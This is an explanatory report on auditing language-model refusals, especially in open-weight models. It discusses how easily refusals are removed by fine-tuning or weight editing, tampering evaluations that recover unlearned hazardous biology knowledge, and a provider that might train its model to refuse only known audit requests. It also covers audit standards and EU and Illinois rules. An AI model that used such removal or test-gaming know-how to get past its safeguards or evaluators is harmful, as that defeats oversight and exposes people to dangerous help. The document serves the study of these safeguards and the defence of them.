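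Privacy is another reason to run a model locally, since a hospital or law firm can then keep its records on its own machines. The toolmaker objects on political grounds, saying that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable and that leaving unrestricted models only to the powerful would entrench their power. He is arguing about who should choose a model's limits, not about whether some users will choose to have none.

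Even Tech Against Terrorism (2026) said, when it launched the pilot, that it was not arguing for a ban on open models. It wanted action on how people evaluate and distribute them. Altered models have many lawful uses, so the 29,000 repositories can't be taken as a count of harmful ones. But a model altered for a good reason still lacks the safeguard, and it will answer an attacker the same way it answers a police trainer.

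### What hosting platforms do

Hugging Face has a content policy, and Jernite said in his statement to CBS News that the company "conducts ongoing moderation" and regularly acts against models, datasets and applications that break the policy. He gave no figures for removals. Tech Against Terrorism still found more than 29,000 repositories openly advertising a lack of safeguards, so Hugging Face evidently doesn't remove every model described that way.

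GitHub, where developers share code, has a policy that leaves removal tools available. It told the Financial Times that it prohibits content directly supporting unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but allows code that people could use to develop malware because such code has educational value. Both companies' positions depend on separating a harmful purpose from a general capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as NPR describes it, similarly says that platforms can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but warns that legitimate and malicious uses can be difficult to tell apart once the weights are public. Such a rule would be easy to apply to the neo-Nazi chatbot, but not to a general-purpose model that has simply stopped refusing requests.

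Tech Against Terrorism wants platforms to look at how models behave instead. It proposes that when an altered copy fails an independent test, companies keep it out of search results, recommendations and app stores, and verify the identity of anyone who wants access. CBS News describes a stricter version, in which public repositories would not carry such models at all. Jernite called the benchmark useful but said that some of the report's recommendations are incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe.

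Hiding altered models from search would probably stop some casual users, including the teenagers who most concern Tech Against Terrorism's director, Adam Hadley. It would be less likely to stop someone who already has a copy or can make one in ten minutes. The toolmaker told NPR that he is working to keep his software available in case platforms remove abliterated models.

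## What do auditing standards say about a control that others can change?

Financial auditors often rely on controls built into software. Instead of repeating every test each year, they may reuse an earlier result if they can show that nobody has changed the program since. For a language model, the equivalent of the program is the weights. The provider of a closed model can show that the weights haven't changed, but it needs extra evidence if it lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Nobody can show that the weights are unchanged in every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

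### Reusing an earlier test

A company's payment software might refuse to pay any invoice that doesn't match a purchase order. The program applies this check the same way every time, unlike a clerk, who could get tired or careless. For this reason, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard on auditing a company's controls over its accounts, allows a method called benchmarking. The auditor tests the automated control once to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating the test if two conditions are met. First, the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. Second, the auditor must verify that the automated control hasn't changed since the baseline.

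The auditor needs evidence that nothing has changed, and how much depends partly on how strictly the company manages changes. A reliable record of when each program was compiled (converted into the form that runs) can help. Benchmarking works especially well for purchased software if the vendor doesn't let customers modify it, and less well for programs that change often.

An unchanged program can still give different results if its data change. In the PCAOB's example, a program calculates interest from a table of rates, so the auditor has to consider the table too. The auditor also has to renew the baseline from time to time, though the standard sets no fixed interval. One reason is that the business may have changed. For example, a control designed for files with only positive amounts stops working when negative amounts appear, even if nobody has changed the control.

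The international standard, ISA 330, is stricter about how often auditors must test a control. Australia's version, *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2021), from the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), conforms with it. Auditors must retest even an unchanged control at least once in every third audit. To establish that it hasn't changed, they must ask the company and also observe or inspect something, such as a log of changes. If the control addresses a risk that the auditor considers significant, they must test it in the current period.

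That last rule would remove much of the shortcut for the most dangerous models. An auditor who thought a model could help someone make a biological weapon would surely call that risk significant, and so would have to test the model's refusals in every audit, however good the change records were. The records would still help show that the result held for the rest of the period.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising its standard ISA 330. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors could still sometimes use evidence from an earlier period, and the draft adds guidance on how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls. Under the draft, auditors could respond to some risks by testing controls alone, but not to significant risks or those with high inherent risk.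 For a model with dangerous knowledge, this would rule out relying only on its safeguards.

Auditors of language models are unlikely to get detailed instructions, because IAASB favours general principles over rules for particular technologies in its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). In its work plan, IAASB (2026) aims to finish the revision in the last quarter of 2027. The board expects to allow at least 18 months before the revision takes effect, so it probably won't apply before 2029.

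### The weights as the program

Both boards wrote these rules for company accounts, so applying them to a model is an analogy. The auditor would begin by identifying what to benchmark. Refusals aren't in a separate piece of code, so the smallest thing the auditor can reliably identify is the whole set of weights. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint of the weight files that, for practical purposes, changes if anyone alters a single weight. The auditor can test the model's refusals, record the fingerprint of the weights tested, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the weights in use.

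A match is useful only if the auditor also knows that all the provider's machines run those weights. The auditor therefore has to find out who can replace the weights, who approves a replacement and whether the log of replacements is complete.

The auditor must also record the settings around the model, which matter in the same way as the table of interest rates. These include its standing instructions, filters and temperature (how randomly it chooses words). Changing any of them can make harmful answers more common without changing the fingerprint.

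The provider of a closed model can supply all this evidence because it holds the weights and runs the machines. Frequent model updates are the practical difficulty. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its model every 24 hours, so a baseline would last one day. Under ISA 330, an auditor considers substantially different controls separately if the company used them at different times.

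With accounting software, the auditor can often judge from a description of a change whether it matters. In AUASB's example, an update that lets the company receive a new report probably doesn't affect earlier evidence, but a change in how the system accumulates data does. Nobody can yet reliably judge whether a change to a model matters from its new weights or the examples used to train them. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions has weakened refusals in some models and strengthened them in others. An auditor should therefore assume that any retraining affects the refusals until a test shows otherwise. Benchmarking will save the most work for a provider that keeps each version in service for months.

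Hosted fine-tuning gives the customer permission to change the program, as if a bank let each borrower adjust the software that calculates their interest. Strict access controls wouldn't prevent these changes, because making them is the service the customer pays for. Each customised version is effectively a new program, so the baseline for the standard model doesn't cover it.

The auditor would need a complete list of customised versions and evidence that the provider tests each one before use and withholds those that fail. The best way to check is to repeat the provider's test on a sample of versions. The PCAOB says that repeating a test in this way ordinarily gives stronger evidence that a control works than inspecting documents, watching people work or asking questions.

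When the company under audit is the provider's customer, such as an insurer, its auditor may have no access to the provider's machines. The US standard lets auditors use a report from the auditor of an outside service, provided that it covers the relevant controls and period. The report must include tests of whether the controls worked, since a description of their design is not evidence that they did. It may also state that the provider's controls are sufficient only if the customer does certain things, and the insurer's auditor then has to check that the insurer does them. Testing the refusals of a customised model is an obvious condition to include, because otherwise the insurer and the provider might each assume that the other was doing it.

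Benchmarking fails for the downloaded copies of an open-weight model taken as a whole, because the developer doesn't control who changes them and can't find out whether they have changed. When an auditor finds weak controls over access to a program, ISA 330 suggests checking logs for signs of misuse or looking for another control that does the same job. The developer has no logs or other controls on other people's computers. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face leave little doubt that people change the weights.

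A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can compare the files with the developer's originals, restrict access to them and log every change. Its auditor could then benchmark that downloaded copy much as they would a closed model. The result would support an opinion about the hospital's system, but not about the same model anywhere else.

### When management sets a control aside

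Even strict controls can fail if the people in charge tell employees to ignore them. For example, a finance director might order staff to record a false sale just before the end of the year. Auditors call this management override. The PCAOB treats it as an inherent limit of any company's controls and requires the auditor to evaluate whether other controls address the risk, such as checks on late or unusual entries and measures that reduce managers' incentives to falsify results. A small company may depend more on close oversight by its audit committee, the part of the board that supervises the audit.

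An executive at a model provider might approve a release that had failed its refusal tests, or a senior engineer might give a favoured customer a version that never refuses. Providers can have good reasons to make such versions, as OpenAI did when it measured what an altered gpt-oss could do. The auditor should therefore ask which versions without refusals exist, who can deploy them and whether anyone independent of the product team reviews exceptions. The auditor should be as suspicious of a change to the weights soon after testing as of an unusual accounting entry on the last day of the year.

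Overriding a control is easier to hide when the auditor's tests are predictable. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests of controls from year to year, and the AUASB says unannounced procedures are particularly relevant to the risk of fraud. A provider that knew which requests the auditor would use could train its model to refuse those specific requests. The auditor can make this harder by writing new requests and sending some to the live service without warning.

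*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on company statements and a wider look at the organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper considers neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet. An auditor today can therefore gather good evidence about how a provider manages changes, but cannot rule out determined deception by the people who run it.

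The rules on override also do little against someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model. They depend on somebody in the company, such as a board member, being able to notice and stop the person responsible, and nobody is in a position to do that when a stranger has a copy of the weights.

### Where the analogy is weak

An invoice check gives the same result every time it gets the same invoice, so an auditor may need only a few tests. A model may refuse a request but answer it when it is reworded or even just repeated. Safety training can still count as a control, because the PCAOB accepts that an effective control may sometimes fail. But the auditor needs a larger sample with repeated attempts, and must decide in advance what failure rate is acceptable. That rate should depend on the subject, since a company can tolerate a few late approvals, but even one complete answer about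 making a weapon might be unacceptable.

People also keep looking for ways around safety training. An unchanged invoice check will probably work as well in its fifth year as in its first, but an unchanged model becomes less safe when somebody discovers a new jailbreak. Its refusals may no longer be good enough even if a matching fingerprint proves that the model is the same. The closest case in the US standard is the program that fails when negative amounts appear. Similarly, a new universal jailbreak should lead the auditor to set a new baseline even if the weights are identical.

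People who commit fraud also try to get around controls, so auditors have some experience with opponents of this kind. The PCAOB notes that controls are usually more likely to fail against fraud than against honest mistakes. However, an employee who probes a company's payment system risks leaving traces that the company can find, while someone who has downloaded a model can experiment on it in private for months.

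There is also a good argument that these standards make safety training look worse than it is. Most people who use an open-weight model probably never alter it, although nobody has counted, so they get the refusals its developer trained into it. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, models with their safety training intact rarely gave an avowed terrorist a usable answer. Auditors accept reasonable rather than absolute assurance that a control achieves its objective, so they don't dismiss a payment control just because a dishonest director could override it. Safety training may work well if the objective is to stop an ordinary assistant from giving dangerous advice to a teenager or someone in distress.

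This argument is convincing for harms that depend on how many people use the model. If one user in a thousand alters the model, its refusals still protect the other 999. The argument is much weaker for harms such as a biological attack, where a few determined people account for most of the risk and are also the most likely to remove the refusals. An auditor could therefore rely on the same safety training when assessing the risk of dangerous advice to ordinary users, but not when assessing the risk of a planned attack.

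The lack of known attacks using altered models doesn't change this. The PCAOB judges a weakness by how likely it is to let an error through and how large the error could be, not by whether an error has occurred. Under both standards, auditors also cannot conclude that a control works just because they have found no errors.

### How long a conclusion lasts

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that auditors state each finding's assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Benchmarking already does this for one assumption, that the program hasn't changed.

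For a closed model, an auditor could add the conditions that nobody outside the company has a copy of the weights and that the provider has blocked every universal jailbreak it knows of. The finding would then stop being valid if the weights were stolen, even if the model in service hadn't changed. For a popular open-weight model, a finding that assumed no altered copies had been published would rarely stay valid for a week, because people publish them so soon after a release.

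The paper also recommends timing reviews according to how quickly things change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically and in depth, do extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automatically monitor settings and the live service's behaviour for changes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* supports a similar division by rating how quickly three kinds of assurance lose their value.

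| What the auditor examines | How fast assurance ages | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| The model, including its refusals | High | Jailbreaks, prompting methods and model designs keep changing |
| The surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring | Medium | Companies change these more slowly than models |
| Governance, such as who can approve or stop a release | Low | Decision rights rarely change |

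These ratings are judgments, but the pace of releases supports the first one. The paper cites an estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. It suggests auditing governance and stable systems annually, and models more often. A new type of jailbreak or a drift in refusals could also prompt an unscheduled review, which would provide limited assurance within six to eight weeks. This is quick for an audit, but a jailbreak could spread online well before the review was finished.

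Evidence about governance lasts longer, but it can't replace evidence about the model. The same paper cites the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and incident procedures but suffered a major data breach in 2017 through known flaws it had not fixed. An AI company could likewise have a careful release committee and a model that doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests.

The paper therefore also considers audits that combine all three levels, and rates their assurance as slow to go out of date because controls at one level can make up for failures at another. For example, monitoring might catch a harmful request that the model failed to refuse. But neither the provider's monitoring nor its release committee covers a downloaded copy of the weights, so an audit of that copy must rely on evidence about the model itself, which is the kind that goes out of date fastest.

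## What do AI laws and codes ask about removable safeguards?

European rules call for developers of the most advanced models to make their safeguards robust against fine-tuning, but set no numerical threshold for robustness. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of whether large developers have complied with the law and have adequate internal controls. This is different from testing what a model does after someone has altered it.

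### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could harm society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it can't cite the model's safeguards as the reason. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that is dangerous without its safeguards stays in the group, so the classification depends on what auditors call inherent risk.

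Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Providers who sign the code promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release and distribute the model. The code's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and holding back the weights at first. The release method matters because a provider's filters don't cover downloaded copies of the model.

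The code also lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk. When providers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin in case someone gets around or switches off the safeguards.

The more a provider's decision relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it, just as an auditor tests a control more if the audit opinion relies on it. A provider that calls a model safe because it refuses dangerous requests must test those refusals thoroughly, including under fine-tuning attacks. A provider could test refusals less if it argues, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that its model is too weak to be dangerous even without them, but it would need strong evidence about the model's abilities. The code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out those abilities as the people likely to misuse the model.

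Providers report their results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For an open-weight model whose case depends on refusals, an obvious condition is that somebody publishes an altered copy.

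Independent outsiders must normally evaluate the model too. After release, providers must also give some outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. There are exceptions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, if the provider knows enough about it and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. An older model could therefore be the reference even if nobody had tested it with its refusals removed.

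The main gap in the code is that it doesn't quantify "sufficiently robust". It doesn't specify how hard the safeguards must be to remove, how many attacks a provider must try or what refusal rate must remain afterwards. It also doesn't mention editing the weights without training, but it lists fine-tuning and jailbreaks only as examples, so a provider could hardly claim that edits don't count. Two providers could test the same model, one with a single weak attack and the other with forty configurations of nine attacks, and both could claim to have followed the code. An auditor would have to judge whether the testing was good enough, guided mainly by the code's requirement to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques".

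Some of the code's remedies also don't suit open weights. If a risk becomes unacceptable, a provider may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. After release, providers can still monitor software repositories and public forums, as the code suggests, and altered copies tend to appear there. *Beyond the Binary* reads the code as encouraging developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on their models.

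The chapter mostly doesn't cover small models, which are the easiest for people to alter and run at home. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text, a model with 8 billion weights would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can add a smaller model to the group if its abilities or impact justify it.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, which are expected to intensify. Those discussions may eventually settle what "sufficiently robust" means, but an outside auditor may not learn the answer unless somebody publishes it.

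### When the person who alters a model becomes its provider

The duties fall on a model's provider, so it matters whether someone who removes a model's refusals becomes the provider of the altered version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

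Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Someone who retrains a whole model would therefore reach the compute threshold only after using about a third as much data as the original developer. Removing refusals can take as few as ten examples, far too few to reach the threshold.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, fixed thresholds apply. The table compares these thresholds with the one GPU-hour that Yang and colleagues needed to remove a small model's refusals by fine-tuning. The comparison assumes a GPU that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second continuously.

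| Change to the model | Computing power | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from a small model | At most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1 hour |
| Threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | Just over a year |
| Threshold for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 106 years |

Even the lower threshold is about 9,000 times what the removal took. Editing out the refusal direction requires no further training, so it barely counts as a change by this measure.

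However, the compute figure is only an indication, and the underlying test includes systemic risk. Removing a very capable model's refusals could greatly raise that risk, so a regulator might argue that whoever removed them has become a provider, even if doing so took little computing power. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, says the degree of change needs a case-by-case assessment. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third rule more firmly and says most fine-tuning won't make anyone a provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

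Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) takes the guidelines to imply that when a change is too small to make the modifier the provider, the original provider stays responsible for the altered model, even if it had no part in the change. On this reading, a company that releases an open-weight model is responsible for altered copies it can't see or correct. The law firm sees a likely exception when someone markets the altered model under their own name or trademark. That might cover a business that sells an altered model, but it would be harder to apply to an anonymous hobbyist, since the Act's definition of making a model available refers to commercial activity.

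The European Commission's guidelines give one reason to expect more of the original provider before release. The Commission makes those who modify a model extensively responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect the risk. That reasoning doesn't excuse the provider from considering small changes, and after three years of published experiments, a provider can easily foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals.

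The position is clearer for hosted fine-tuning, where customers fine-tune a model through the provider's interface and the provider keeps the weights. The Commission uses fine-tuning through an interface as an example when it says that who controls a model's weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. The Commission could therefore treat a customer's version as part of the provider's own model. The provider's duty to assess and reduce risk throughout the model's life would then cover customised versions. An auditor would have good reason to ask for test results for those versions, even if the customer chose all the training examples.

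### Guidance and audits in the United States

The main U.S. federal guidance on this subject is voluntary and unfinished. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1, which covers models useful for both good and harmful purposes. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says the draft outlines voluntary best practices and was open for public comment until 15 March 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, still calls it a draft. An auditor could use it as a source of good practice, but developers are not required to follow it.

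Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must update it every year. They must also hire an independent auditor annually, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

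Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines the developer's compliance with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. As Skadden and other law firms describe it, this duty does not require the auditor to test the model, with or without its refusals. An auditor could therefore give a favourable report on a developer whose open-weight model loses its refusals after an hour of further training.

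An audit could still cover the removal of safeguards if the developer's own framework addressed it. If the developer had promised to fine-tune a copy of the model to behave harmfully before each open release, the auditor could check whether it had done so. If it had promised only ordinary refusal tests, running them properly would keep that promise, so a developer that promises less can more easily get a favourable audit.

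The term "internal controls" might also allow a broader audit, since safety training can itself count as a control. But according to DLA Piper (2026), the Act doesn't define the term, and its one example is appointing and empowering the senior staff who carry out the framework, which suggests controls over people and decisions. A cautious auditor might still ask for removal tests, since auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier model safety. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Act gives the auditor access to all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, so the developer would have to hand over any test results that meet that standard. The public might not see those results, because developers publish only a summary and a redacted report, and may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

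The Act also requires developers to publish a transparency report before they release a new model or "substantially" modify an existing one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Act doesn't define "substantial", so it's unclear whether a small change that weakens refusals would count. This duty applies to the developer, not to a stranger who edits a downloaded copy.

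Illinois requires annual audits, while New York's RAISE Act and California's frontier AI law do not. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two. California's AB 1405 deals with AI auditors, not with what a developer's model must withstand. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a provision under which compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules could replace the Illinois audit.

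Neither the EU nor Illinois requires both of the things an auditor of safety training would need. The European code requires tests of safeguards under attack but not an annual audit opinion like the one very large platforms must obtain, while Illinois requires such an opinion but not the tests.

### Should removal tests come before open release?

*Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should release weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks can be reduced effectively. It proposes replacing the simple choice between open and closed release with tiers, in which more capable models need stronger evidence. It argues in part that other measures don't work after release. Licences that forbid misuse are hard to enforce, and it cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite such a ban. It also notes that developers have no shared standard,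 so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Opponents of such duties worry that they would end open release, at least for advanced models. That worry would be justified if the law required refusals to survive a determined attack. Such a rule would have blocked the release of all 21 models in the main *TamperBench* comparison, including many that could do little harm. Hospitals, researchers and small companies would lose models they can run and adapt themselves. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face has made a similar objection to some proposed limits on altered copies.

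Requiring developers to run a test is less drastic than requiring them to pass it. Under a rule modelled on OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, developers would have to assess whether the altered model is too dangerous, but they could comply even if anyone could remove the model's refusals. Most of the disagreement would then be about where to set the danger threshold and whether to count only the risk that a release adds beyond that of models already available.

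Cost is a better objection to testing. A university or a start-up could not match the computing budget that OpenAI's test assumed. The European code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. A cheaper test, such as fine-tuning and editing a copy of the model with published methods, would reveal less about what a well-funded attacker could achieve, but almost any developer could afford it.

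The European Commission exempts open-source models from some paperwork because they support research and growth, but withdraws the exemption once a model has systemic risk. A developer may still release such a model openly if it judges the risk acceptable under the code. It must make that judgment before the release, while it can still withhold the weights.

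## What should an auditor test, and what can the opinion say?

An auditor should test the model version the opinion will cover, with the safeguards it will have in use. For a closed model, that means testing the provider's whole service. For an open-weight model, it includes testing copies whose refusals testers have tried to remove. Neither the European code nor the Illinois law sets a number of tests, so the auditor has to work one out and then claim no more in the opinion than the tests support.

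### Writing down the claim first

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, which attackers it is considering and what it assumes. For example, if its usage policy forbids cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. AISI recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

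The first step matters most to an auditor because it determines what counts as a failure. An open-weight model can meet the requirement "the model refuses to help with biological weapons" even if anyone can remove its refusals in an hour. A requirement that a skilled person with the weights can't get such help is much harder to meet. Given the results of Hossain and colleagues, refusals alone would probably not meet it.

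The claim also has to name a release route. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of deploying a model, because the same model may have different protections on different platforms. It also asks developers to report how a model performs once someone has bypassed its safeguards.

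*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) explains that aircraft certification requires tests at the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system needs a test of the whole system. AI evaluation often falls short of this standard. The paper cites a finding that more than 57 percent of measures for responsible AI target the model, while only 3 percent target the full system. Under the aviation rule, auditors would need to test altered copies of a model to support claims about them.

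### What tampering reveals that prompts miss

A tampering evaluation tests a model's behaviour and capabilities after attempts to remove its safeguards. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with ordinary prompt attacks on the same versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

In the main experiment, the researchers used eight unlearning methods to train the model to lose knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by the developers of TAR, the method that simulates tampering during training, for a total of 65 models. They tried 11 attacks on each model. Five used only the prompt, and six changed the model's activations or weights.

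The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 percent. For each method, it shows the version that best combined unlearning with keeping ordinary ability.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
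| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who used only prompts would have seen the circuit-breaker model score close to chance and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering restored the score almost to its original level. TAR resisted tampering best, but it lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, so few people would want to use the model.

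Prompt tests can only show that a model's worst behavior is at least as bad as the worst answer found. Testers can't try every prompt because there are more possible 20-token inputs than particles in the known universe. Tampering avoids much of this search by changing the model until ordinary questions bring out what it knows. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. AISI staff on the team also tried a prompt attack that their colleagues hadn't seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

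These results suggest that tampering is useful even for a closed model that no customer can alter, because it can indicate how much an undiscovered jailbreak might extract. Che and colleagues compare the approach to designing a building to withstand several times its intended load. The test is more direct for an open-weight model, since attackers can tamper with it themselves. A more skilled attacker might still extract more than the testers did, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* goes too far in describing tampering tests as giving tighter upper bounds on the worst case.

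The study has other limits. All its models came from one fairly small model, and results on these biology questions didn't strongly predict results on a different biology test from AISI. The researchers also tested refusals in nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Tampering worked on every type of safety training, and fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts. But with only nine models, they found no clear evidence that those most vulnerable to tampering were also the most vulnerable to the main set of prompt attacks.

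### How often developers publish such tests

Few developers of open-weight models have reported tampering tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the technical reports for ten leading language model families released in 2025. It covered the most popular model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for gpt-oss. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, but none mentioned training the model to resist tampering.

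An auditor should still ask the other developers for unpublished results. Testing practice may also be changing. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines says it fine-tuned versions of its Inkling models to assess their risk without safety training, because refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" once the weights are open. Z.AI, one of the nine developers that had reported no tampering test, has since co-written the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. The framework calls tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before open release, so an auditor of Z.AI's next open-weight model could reasonably ask for the results of such tests.

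When developers claim that a safeguard resists tampering, the auditor needs to know who tested it. Casper and colleagues report that papers on new defences often claim resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack these defences, even the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many fail within dozens.

Examples and steps are different units, which makes the gap look larger than it is. If each step used eight examples, 300 steps would use 2,400. It is therefore better to compare defences by the time and money needed to defeat them. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though obtaining suitable training data could add to the cost.

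### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. An auditor is examining a closed model and wants an audit risk of 5 percent. Inherent risk is 100 percent, and for simplicity safety training is the only control. After examining how the provider tests refusals and who can change the weights, the auditor sets control risk at 30 percent. The highest acceptable detection risk is then:

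detection risk = 5% / (100% × 30%) = 16.7%

If the auditor doesn't rely on safety training, control risk is 100 percent and detection risk must be 5 percent.

These percentages determine how many requests the auditor has to test. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a failure rate of 1 percent, meaning that the model gives a harmful answer to one in every 100 requests of the kind the opinion covers. Each random test then has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that n independent tests all find nothing is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance equal to the detection risk and solving for n gives:

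n = ln(detection risk) / ln(1 − failure rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the auditor rounds the answer up. The auditor needs 179 tests without a failure for a detection risk of 16.7 percent, and 299 for a detection risk of 5 percent.

| Failure rate to detect | Tests if control risk is 30% | Tests if control risk is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 59 |
| 1% | 179 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,791 | 2,995 |

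In this example, relying on safety training reduces the number of tests needed by about 40 percent. The failure rate the auditor chooses to test for has a much larger effect, since detecting a rate of 0.1 percent takes about ten times as many tests as detecting 1 percent. A model that fails on 0.1 percent of requests would still pass all 299 tests about three times out of four.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful answer. If an automatic judge misses one in five, a model with a 1 percent failure rate has a 0.8 percent chance of revealing a failure on each test, and the auditor needs 373 clean tests instead of 299. Even if the judge misses nothing, allowing for one failure raises the number from 299 to 473. The auditor has to choose how many failures to allow before starting, because otherwise they could keep adding tests after each failure until the result looked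 acceptable.

### Why clean tests say nothing about an altered copy

Suppose that the released model passes all 299 tests because it never fails. It would pass whether an altered copy answered 2 percent of the same requests or 95 percent. A test result is evidence for one possibility over another only if it is more likely under the first. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of 299 clean tests if the altered copy refuses / chance of 299 clean tests if the altered copy complies

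Both chances are the same here, so the ratio is 1 and the tests are no evidence either way. Running 2,995 tests on the released model wouldn't change that.

Young's results for the two OLMo models show that an auditor can't assume that models that refuse reliably are also harder to alter. If they were, the ratio would differ from 1.

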